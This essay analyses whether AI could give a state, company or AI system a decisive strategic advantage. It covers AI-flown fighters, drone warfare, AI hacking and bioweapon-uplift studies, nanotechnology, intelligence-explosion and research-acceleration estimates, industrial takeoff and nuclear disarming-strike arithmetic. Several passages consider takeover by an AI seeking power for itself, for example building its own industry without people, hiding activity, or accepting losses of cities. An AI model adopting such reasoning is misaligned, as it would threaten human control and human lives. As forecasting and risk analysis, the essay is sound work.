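In August 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The conditions favored the program, which received its opponent's exact position at every moment and made head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid pilots to practice. It was superhuman in the simulator,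 much as Ataraxos is at Stratego.

Moving AI pilots from simulators to real aircraft took years. In December 2022, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and its partners first let AI fly a modified F-16, called the X-62A, through fighter maneuvers on 12 test flights. In 2023, AI flew the same aircraft against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA describes this as the first such test in the air, and officials did not say who won.

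In many of these flights, a computer still simulated the sensor readings. In April 2026 the X-62A used its own infrared sensor to find and intercept a real training jet, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) counts 27 intercepts in eight flights. A related project tested software that keeps an autonomous aircraft within limits its operators set. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A aircraft hosts Lockheed Martin’s tactical AI* describes another system, which trained in simulation and then used the real aircraft to practice evading missiles.

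DARPA (2026) announced in July that AI was now flying an F-16 from the regular fleet, with a pilot aboard who can flip a switch to take back control. The program's manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in the confusion of real war. The uncrewed fighters the Air Force wants to fly alongside its pilots are still in development, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* describes them as semi-autonomous.

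Six years after the 5–0 win, AI fighter pilots were still in testing. Some of the delay comes from peacetime caution about crashing an expensive jet or killing a test pilot, and a government at war would accept more risk. But part of the work has been to replace the simulator's perfect information with readings from real sensors, and that would still be necessary in a war.

### Drones in Ukraine

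The war in Ukraine has run through the same stages far more quickly, with cheaper weapons. The enemy has adapted quickly too. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that one type of satellite-guided artillery shell hit its target about 70% of the time when it first arrived. Six weeks later, after Russia had adjusted its jamming, the figure was about 6%.

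Jamming also cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Both sides responded with drones that trail a long optical fiber, which jamming cannot affect and which needs no AI. Another solution is software that lets a drone steer itself over the last stretch of its flight. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) reports that this raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. If that holds up in wide use, AI has added far more to the value of each drone than a small improvement in its engine or airframe could.

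Such drones are useful only in enormous numbers, so a brilliant designer without factories would have had little effect on the war in Ukraine. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. Ukrainian officials said the country produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024.

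Speed could still give one side a lasting advantage. Suppose each new design works for six weeks before the enemy counters it. A side that fields a new design every twelve weeks has the advantage half the time, while one that does so every five weeks always has a design the enemy hasn't yet countered. AI could help an army develop designs that quickly, but the army would also have to build and distribute them in time. The enemy could use AI to find countermeasures sooner, so the advantage would depend mainly on how far one side's AI and factories were ahead of the other's.

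### Cyber operations

Software doesn't need a factory. An attacker can test an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) on a copy of the flawed software, then reproduce the exploit at no cost. Testing and production, which are slow for ordinary weapons, take little time, so a better designer makes much more difference with exploits than with fighter jets.

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general use. These organizations used it to find and fix flaws in their own software, in an initiative called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding flaws from exploiting them.

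Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests that mostly measure exploitation. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though plausibly anywhere from three to thirteen. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could often turn a flaw into full control over what a program does, which earlier models rarely did.

The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. At 21 major organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 average. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models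 were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's main advantage may be raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious. That would still save people a lot of work checking what the AI finds.

Tests on simulated networks come closer to a real operation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model was significantly better than its predecessors at multi-step attacks. Quinn noted at the time that AISI could not tell whether the model could do serious harm to well-defended systems.

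By December there was stronger evidence. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest simulated network the institute had built, which had no deliberately planted flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), urging every organization to reconsider its risks.

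Attacks in the real world have so far been less novel. On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. In the agency's view, the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and their tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked before (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. These attackers mostly used cheap open models or resold access, so the November warning is a poor guide to what a government could do with the best models.

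Defenders use the same technology. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. But Amdahl's law applies to defense too. If finding a flaw takes a day and installing the repair on every machine takes thirty, instant discovery shortens the process from 31 days to 30. Attackers have no equivalent delay, so faster AI may favor them until organizations learn to install repairs within hours.

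Breaking into computers also isn't enough to win a war. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours, largely by operating switches by hand. An attacker with far better AI could strike many more systems at once, and repair crews would have to divide their time among them. But to keep those systems down, the attacker would still need either to do lasting physical damage or to find new ways in faster than defenders could close them.

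### Biology and chemistry

A lack of practical skill has long been an obstacle to making biological and chemical weapons. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), a history of state and terrorist programs, argues that money and published knowledge were often not enough. Programs also depended heavily on skills that people learned by working alongside experienced colleagues, and secrecy and bad management kept those skills from spreading. A language model might weaken this barrier if it can teach through text what people in laboratories usually learn in person.

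AI companies have concluded that they can no longer rule this out. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic announced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model would substantially help people with a basic scientific education make such weapons, but unlike with earlier models, it could not exclude the possibility. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI also treated its system as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

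Randomized trials with novices have had different results for work on paper than for work in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology questions to answer at a computer. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on most of the tests that had expert scores.

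Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), tested 153 novices in a laboratory over eight weeks. About 5% of those with language models completed the full set of core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. That is roughly four people against five, a difference too small to be meaningful. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a wide uncertainty range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

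These trials fit the bottleneck argument, since help with knowledge did not produce a similar gain in hands-on work. But the laboratory trial tested beginners, and it used models from mid-2025, which are far behind those of late 2026. A trained scientist already has the practical skills, so AI's advice might remove whatever obstacle remains.

Amdahl's law also has little to say about rare successes, where the chance of getting through every stage matters more than the total time. Suppose a project has five stages and a 50% chance of success at each. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. If AI raises each chance to only 60%, the total rises to nearly 8%, or two and a half times as much. A gain too small to detect in a trial of any one stage could therefore still be important if it applied to all of them. Conversely, a single stage at which AI gives no help, and almost everyone fails,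 keeps the total low however much the others improve. (Whether a disease could cause extinction is a further question, and a much harder one to answer from trials like these.)

### Could a superintelligence skip the stages?

Some people who expect catastrophe think a superintelligence would avoid most of this by inventing something entirely new. Their usual example is *molecular nanotechnology*, a proposal by the engineer K. Eric Drexler for machines that would build things by placing molecules one by one. If such a machine could copy itself, the production stage would almost disappear, because a gram of machines would need only 30 doublings to become a thousand tonnes. Nearly all the difficulty would lie in getting the first machine to work.

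In *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?*, Yudkowsky argues that Drexler based his designs on well-tested physical laws, so anyone who says the designs cannot work must explain which law is wrong. Living things are also evidence that molecular machinery is possible, since every cell contains protein machines that build other machines. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses organisms as a guide to what a much smarter engineer might achieve.

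This is a good argument that such machines are possible, but it leaves open how long they would take to develop. titotal, a computational physicist, examines one version in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, with advice on the experimental side from the physicist Philip Moriarty. That version would use diamond-like materials that no organism builds with. Experimenters in this area have struggled to put even individual atoms where they want them, and are a very long way from building a machine that copies itself.

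Calculation alone cannot overcome this difficulty. The laws that govern atoms are known, but solving the equations accurately takes a great deal of computation. For the method that chemists usually treat as the standard of accuracy, computing time grows roughly with the seventh power of the number of atoms. Doubling the number of atoms makes the calculation take 128 times as long, and a computer a million times faster could handle a system only about seven times larger. Faster methods exist, but their errors can be large enough to change the prediction of whether a reaction works, so someone has to run an experiment to find out.

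*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* predicts that even a superintelligence would need good laboratories, a series of prototypes and detailed reports on how each one failed. To the objection that an experienced engineer can design a new circuit board that works the first time, the essay replies that the engineer builds the board from chips that other people have already tested and described. The designer of the first molecular machine would have no catalog of reliable parts.

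AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, supports both sides. It has predicted more than 200 million structures without the enormous physics simulations that people once expected the task to require. This is strong evidence against the view that a calculation too large to carry out must remain a barrier. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over several decades, and no such archive exists for machines unlike anything in nature. Protein machines would therefore be a more plausible route for an AI than diamond-like ones, and titotal's criticism applies to them less directly.

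Those who expect a fast leap reply that the number of experiments needed is not fixed. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down by the need to do physical experiments?* argues that theory can partly replace experiment, and that people rarely extract all the information their results contain. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, contrasts software, where engineers try things constantly because failure is cheap, with space probes, where failure is expensive. It also cites the project to read the human genome, which finished two years early because better methods and equipment allowed most of the mapping to be done in the last two years.

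The genome project is a fair example of how far new methods can shorten a task. But those methods and machines took years to build and test, and much of that work happened while the project was under way. Space probes are also a useful comparison, but engineers test their components thoroughly on the ground, and some missions still fail.

*If Anyone Builds It* suggests that a superintelligence might think at least 10,000 times faster than a person. During a six-week experiment, it would then have the equivalent of more than a thousand years to think. It could use that time to analyze the previous experiment thoroughly and plan the next one well, but it would still have to wait six weeks for the current one to finish.

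Automated laboratories could remove some of the delay. A robot that runs around the clock works 168 hours a week, about four times as many as a person with a 40-hour job, and a company can buy more robots. This would greatly speed up experiments limited by human labor, but not those that have to wait for something to grow or wear out. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford who has built AI research systems, told Hall that current automation can handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. He added that the laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

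How much all this matters depends on how many experiments a very capable AI would still need, which nobody knows. Suppose a program spends 30% of its time on design, 50% on testing and 20% on production. If design became instant, the program would run 1.4 times as fast. If better simulation and robots also cut testing time to a fifth, it would run 3.3 times as fast, and production would take up two-thirds of the remaining time.

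## How fast a lead in AI could grow

A country whose AI cuts years off weapons development gains little if its rivals have equally good AI three months later. If rivals stay close behind throughout, nobody gains a decisive strategic advantage, so the argument usually depends on a takeoff fast enough to turn a short head start into an enormous gap.

The idea dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it let people keep it under control.

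This leaves open how large each improvement would be and how long it would take. If one redesign made the machine 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the machine would keep improving forever but never become more than about 21% better than the original.

### When each improvement comes sooner

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) put Good's idea in a form that data can help settle. They ask what happens once AI systems do all AI research, even if no one adds more chips, so that progress comes from better software. Software that is twice as efficient gets the same performance from half the computing power. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, meaning all the work anyone has done on the problem so far.

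After efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But the easiest discoveries tend to come first, and the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2

times as long as the one before. At *r* = 2, the work grows by a factor of 1.41 while the speed doubles, so each doubling takes 0.71 times as long. At *r* = 0.7, the work grows by a factor of 2.69, and each doubling takes 1.35 times as long. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

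| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 4,500 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 13 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 19 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 10 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 8 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. At *r* = 2, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in a little over ten months, which is impossible. Returns must fall by the time software approaches the limit of what the chips can do, so how far a lead can grow depends heavily on how many doublings happen before they do.

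Eth and Davidson conclude from past progress that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. One of the better estimates, for programs that recognize images, puts *r* at about 1.4. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated *r* at about 0.8 for Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually good records of their experiments. In a later paper with Tom Houlden, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, centered on 1.2. The table shows that this range allows very different outcomes.

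The usual way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of the resources put into research. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses a flaw in this approach. Some new methods help only a little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at the scale where a company discovers it, and four times as efficient once the company has a thousand times as much computing power. With fixed computing power, the company would have gained only the factor of 1.1.

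Davidson thinks the resulting error is small, because companies probably compare old and new methods every few months, before their computing power has grown much. But even a small error could matter. In another of his invented examples, correcting for scale lowers one year's gain from about 3.3 times to 2.5 times. That is about a quarter less on a logarithmic scale, enough to lower an *r* of 1.2 to 0.9. He wants AI companies to publish the data needed to settle this.

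### Harder ideas and limited computing power

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that people who expect an intelligence explosion underestimate how quickly good ideas run out. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but *r* already takes them into account. An eighteenfold increase is about four doublings of research effort, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times over the same period, which implies an *r* of about 5. Ideas can become much harder to find and still come quickly enough for an explosion if better technology adds enough researchers. Thorstad's stronger point is that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance,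 as in chess ratings. A thousandfold gain in efficiency might therefore make AI much less than a thousand times as capable.

Ege Erdil, who worked on the estimates of *r* at Epoch AI, puts more weight on computing power. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. The number of researchers and the supply of chips grew together, so it is hard to tell from the record which of them drove progress. If the two matter equally and the number of chips is fixed, doubling the number of researchers produces only half as many doublings of efficiency as the record suggests. An *r* of 1.2 then becomes 0.6, and each doubling takes about 1.6 times as long as the one before.

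Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also make experiments need less computing power, so a fixed number of chips can run more of them. This works if the results of small experiments reliably predict what works in large models. But if researchers have to test ideas at close to full scale, and full-scale training keeps using all the chips available, the number of experiments stays about the same. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four leading AI companies to estimate how well researchers can substitute for computing power. They found that researchers could substitute for it easily under one set of assumptions, but hardly at all under the assumption that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models.

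Training time is another obstacle, since training a large model from scratch takes months. In the example with *r* at 2, the tenth doubling takes only four days. Companies would have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs, or improve existing models without retraining them from scratch. Eth and Davidson think such workarounds are possible, though time spent shortening the runs would leave less time for making the models more capable.

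### How much AI speeds up AI research now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organization were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labor. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning was still a tiny share of the agents' output, and OpenAI expected the tasks hardest to automate to become the bottleneck.

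According to newer figures that OpenAI published in November, its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. If a project required one task of each kind, and success at one were independent of success at the other, agents would complete it without help only about 20% of the time.

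Much of a researcher's value lies in choosing which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from coding. A model or a human expert designed experiments for eight AI research problems and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end chip. For each problem, Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much chip time each model needed to match the best attempt by any of the 24 experts.

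The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of chip time, has kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Models have therefore become much faster at matching an expert's final result, but their progress beyond that point has not accelerated.

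Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecast of AI progress. The probability that better experimental judgment alone would cause a runaway acceleration rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive. The problems in their test were easy to check and gave quick feedback, and the test left out choosing which problems to work on, which may be the hardest part of research to automate.

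METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying the combined effect of such gains and interviewed about 15 employees. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of AI tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analyzing the tests give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

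Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, an argument that the unreleased models rule out.

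Progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on a similar index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to models that reason at length before answering. A doubling on its own is therefore weak evidence of a feedback loop. But METR's comparison period began in March 2024, so the recent doubling is in addition to that earlier speedup.

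Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what METR's result would imply about researchers. Progress comes from both more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power supplies between a third and a half of normal progress and grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total, though Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. Algorithmic progress needs both researchers and experiments. If these matter equally, making it 2 to 3 times as fast without more chips takes 4 to 9 times as much research labor. Ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra roughly estimates ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times.

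Cotra says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The same calculation also partly supports skeptics, because a tenfold increase in research labor would have only doubled the pace of progress. For the pace to double again, the next models would have to multiply researchers' work by enough to make up for new ideas being harder to find and chips being scarce. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

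Algorithms already seem to drive most of the progress in AI. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that they had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, although he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese technology article, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. That is less than outsiders had usually assumed, but a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest models may still have used more.

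Algorithmic advances could make leads either longer or shorter. A rival that lacks the algorithms cannot catch up just by buying more chips. But an employee who knows an algorithm can take it elsewhere, and anyone who obtains it can use it immediately. If the best models need less computing power than people thought, more companies and countries could also build them.

### What three months are worth

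To see how large a gap a lead creates, one needs to know how fast AI is improving. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. If two companies follow the same path at the same pace, the leader's software is more efficient by a factor of

6^(*speed* × *lead in years*)

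where *speed* is the pace of progress relative to that estimate.

| Lead | Normal pace | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Three months | 1.6 | 2.4 | 88 |
| Six months | 2.4 | 6 | 7,776 |

At the normal pace of progress, a rival that is three months behind can catch up by using 1.6 times as many chips. If progress were ten times as fast, the rival would need 88 times as many, more than any serious competitor could buy. Neither side has to do anything new to widen the gap, because a three-month lead represents more progress when the pace is faster.

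The feedback loop could widen the gap even without a general speedup. Suppose two companies have equally efficient software and the same chips, but one hands its research over to AI three months before the other. Each company's software efficiency first doubles three months after its handover, so the first company is ahead by a factor of 2 when the second hands over its research. If *r* is 2, the lead grows to a factor of nearly 3 after another three months and nearly 12 after six. If *r* is 0.7, the lead shrinks to a factor of 1.7 after three months and 1.5 after six. As long as neither company copies the other, a lead therefore tends to grow if *r* is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

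Even a large lead in efficiency can leave the weaker side with a real chance of winning. Obscuro, the Fog of War chess program, gained roughly 16 to 45 Elo points each time its thinking time doubled. A factor of 88 is about six and a half doublings, which at that rate would add 100 to 290 points, enough to score between 64% and 84% against the weaker side. Better training could help far more than longer thinking time, and a company could instead use its efficiency to run 88 times as many agents.

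### Fast, slow and crowded takeoffs

A fast takeoff would last weeks or months, and rivals might not realize until too late that it had begun. In a slow takeoff, AI would transform the economy over several years, with many companies and governments taking part. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At its usual growth of about 3% a year, the economy takes about 23 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would mean faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

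*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one side could gain a decisive lead without a fast takeoff, which many people assume is necessary. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does today, a country one year ahead of its rivals would be as far ahead as a country with a ten-year lead is now. A lead of ordinary length could then be decisive even though everyone could see the takeoff happening.

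This assumes that rivals still take a year to catch up. They catch up by reading published research, hiring each other's staff, stealing secrets and studying finished products, and AI could speed up all of these. If copying also became ten times as fast, a one-year lag would shrink to about five weeks, and the technological gap would be no larger than it is today. LeCun's view that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry would then hold even during a takeoff. Kokotajlo's argument applies best to things that rivals cannot copy quickly, such as chip factories, and to a leader that keeps its best systems secret.

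Leading companies keep their best systems to themselves for a time. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan's charts end with three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model was clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. OpenAI also had an unreleased model from November. Rivals can copy less from a model they cannot use, and they may misjudge how far behind they are. But at least two companies had such models at the same time, which fits a takeoff with several contenders better than one with a single runaway leader.

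In a takeoff with many competitors, those behind the leader could pool their chips and researchers to catch up, or a government could force companies to merge. An AI system seeking power for itself would compete with other AI systems as well as with people. That might prevent any one system from dominating, but people could still lose control if the systems together took over more and more of the economy.

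The speed of a takeoff is partly a choice. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules. According to Kaplan, Pachocki later proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text after its initial training. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed level. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned that measuring text prediction at that stage misses whatever a model learns in later training. He also wrote that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight.

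A limit that every leading company observed would tend to shrink leads by giving those behind time to catch up. A company that slowed down alone would lose its lead. Partial restrictions may also do little to slow the overall pace. When OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August, the computing power it devoted to experiments with models of that class fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI found that work on its other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed.

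### From software to factories and robots

An explosion in software would leave the leader with the same chips, power stations and factories as before. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes how the feedback could spread beyond software. AI first improves its own software, then designs better chips, and finally takes over the whole process of making chips, from mining to construction. Each new feedback loop speeds up the others but takes longer to start, because companies have to build and install physical equipment.

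In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar apply the same idea to the rest of industry. At first, AI would direct human workers, who could produce much more with constant expert instructions. Later, robots would build factories that make more robots, so the robot workforce would grow with the number of factories and human labor would no longer limit growth.

Even so, a lead in industry would grow much more slowly than one in software. Suppose robots and the factories that make them doubled in number every year, far faster than any large industry grows now. If both sides started with the same industrial base, a three-month head start would give the leader only 19% more robots. To have ten times as many, it would need a head start of more than three years.

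The sides would also start from different bases. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories in China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in the United States. That is a ratio of nearly nine to one, or a little over three doublings. If both countries' installation rates doubled every year from the 2024 figures, an American company with better AI would need a head start of about three years just to match China's rate. Better AI could shorten the doubling time or make each robot more useful. It could also make better use of existing equipment, as car makers did when they switched to building aircraft and tanks in the Second World War.

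An AI system trying to do without people would face an even larger task. It would need mines, refineries, chip plants and power stations that could keep one another running, though it would not have to outproduce every country. Its progress would be limited by whichever of these took longest to build, and a modern chip plant takes years. Thousands of new factories and their power lines would also be much harder to hide than an important training run, which a company could hide inside an existing data center.

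## Whether a lead could defeat a nuclear-armed rival

A country that used AI to out-research and out-build everyone else would still face rivals able to destroy its cities within an hour. To turn its lead into domination, it would need a way to overcome their nuclear deterrents.

### When an advantage is decisive

Nick Bostrom coined the term *decisive strategic advantage* in *Superintelligence* for a lead that allows complete world domination. Its holder could set up a *singleton*, his term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Pimpale, a researcher at the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, considers this definition too vague for judging particular scenarios. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale instead requires that the holder have both the ability and the plausible political will to stop every rival from developing stronger technology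 while continuing its own development.

Pimpale's definition is stricter than Bostrom's because it requires the will to use an advantage, which Bostrom treated as separate from having one. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and for several years after that the Soviet Union had few ways to deliver its own. Some senior American officers favored a preventive war, but President Eisenhower balked at the number of people it would kill. The United States arguably had a decisive advantage under Bostrom's definition and declined to use it, but under Pimpale's definition it never had one.

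Pimpale's definition is looser in another respect, because halting other countries' research is enough to meet it, and that is far less than ruling them. It even covers an enforceable treaty that puts a group of countries in charge of advanced AI and punishes any that break away, so a decisive advantage in this sense need not be a catastrophe.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a decisive advantage from an *overwhelming* one, which would let the winner prevail with almost no losses. Against a nuclear power, a side with only a decisive advantage could win but lose several cities. An AI system acting for itself might give such losses less weight. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the reasons people hold back from exploiting an advantage may not apply to an AI. For instance, few people would stake everything they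 own on an even chance of doubling it, but a system that maximized its average result would take the bet at slightly better odds.

### What nuclear weapons protect

Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. The political scientist James Fearon gives North Korea as an example in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power was its ally. Today, North Korea's nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, even though the United States has thousands more.

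Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which the stronger side can throw the other even if it cares less about the outcome. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country fighting for its survival can outbid a stronger one that wants something less important. AI could therefore make a country enormously rich without giving it much ability to conquer a nuclear-armed one. AI could still help a country win smaller contests, such as those over marginal territory, and Fearon expects that the first armies that use it well will make some gains of this kind.

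This protection depends on a *retaliatory force*, the weapons that would survive a first attack and could be used to strike back. A *disarming strike* is an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they can be used. Nuclear states guard against one by hiding weapons in submarines, moving them on trucks or burying them in hardened silos. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who work on AI and nuclear deterrence at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed the subject on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Lalwani named three general ways to defeat a retaliatory force: finding and destroying all the weapons, disrupting the command networks that carry the order to launch, or intercepting the missiles in flight.

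### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has 200 hidden weapons, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average two survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99^200, or about 13%. To raise that to 90%, the attacker would need a 99.95% chance of destroying each weapon.

Missile defense makes the attacker's task easier. If interceptors stop 90% of the surviving weapons, each of the original 200 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through. The chance that none gets through rises to 82%, which leaves an 18% risk of at least one nuclear explosion in the attacker's country. If the defender hides 400 weapons instead of 200, that risk rises to 33%.

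These figures all assume that the attack on each weapon succeeds or fails independently, and a shared failure would change them greatly. If every weapon needs a launch order sent through the same network, an attacker who disables that network prevents them all from being launched. But a shared failure can also hurt the attacker. If decoys mislead the system used to locate the weapons, the attacker will miss many of them.

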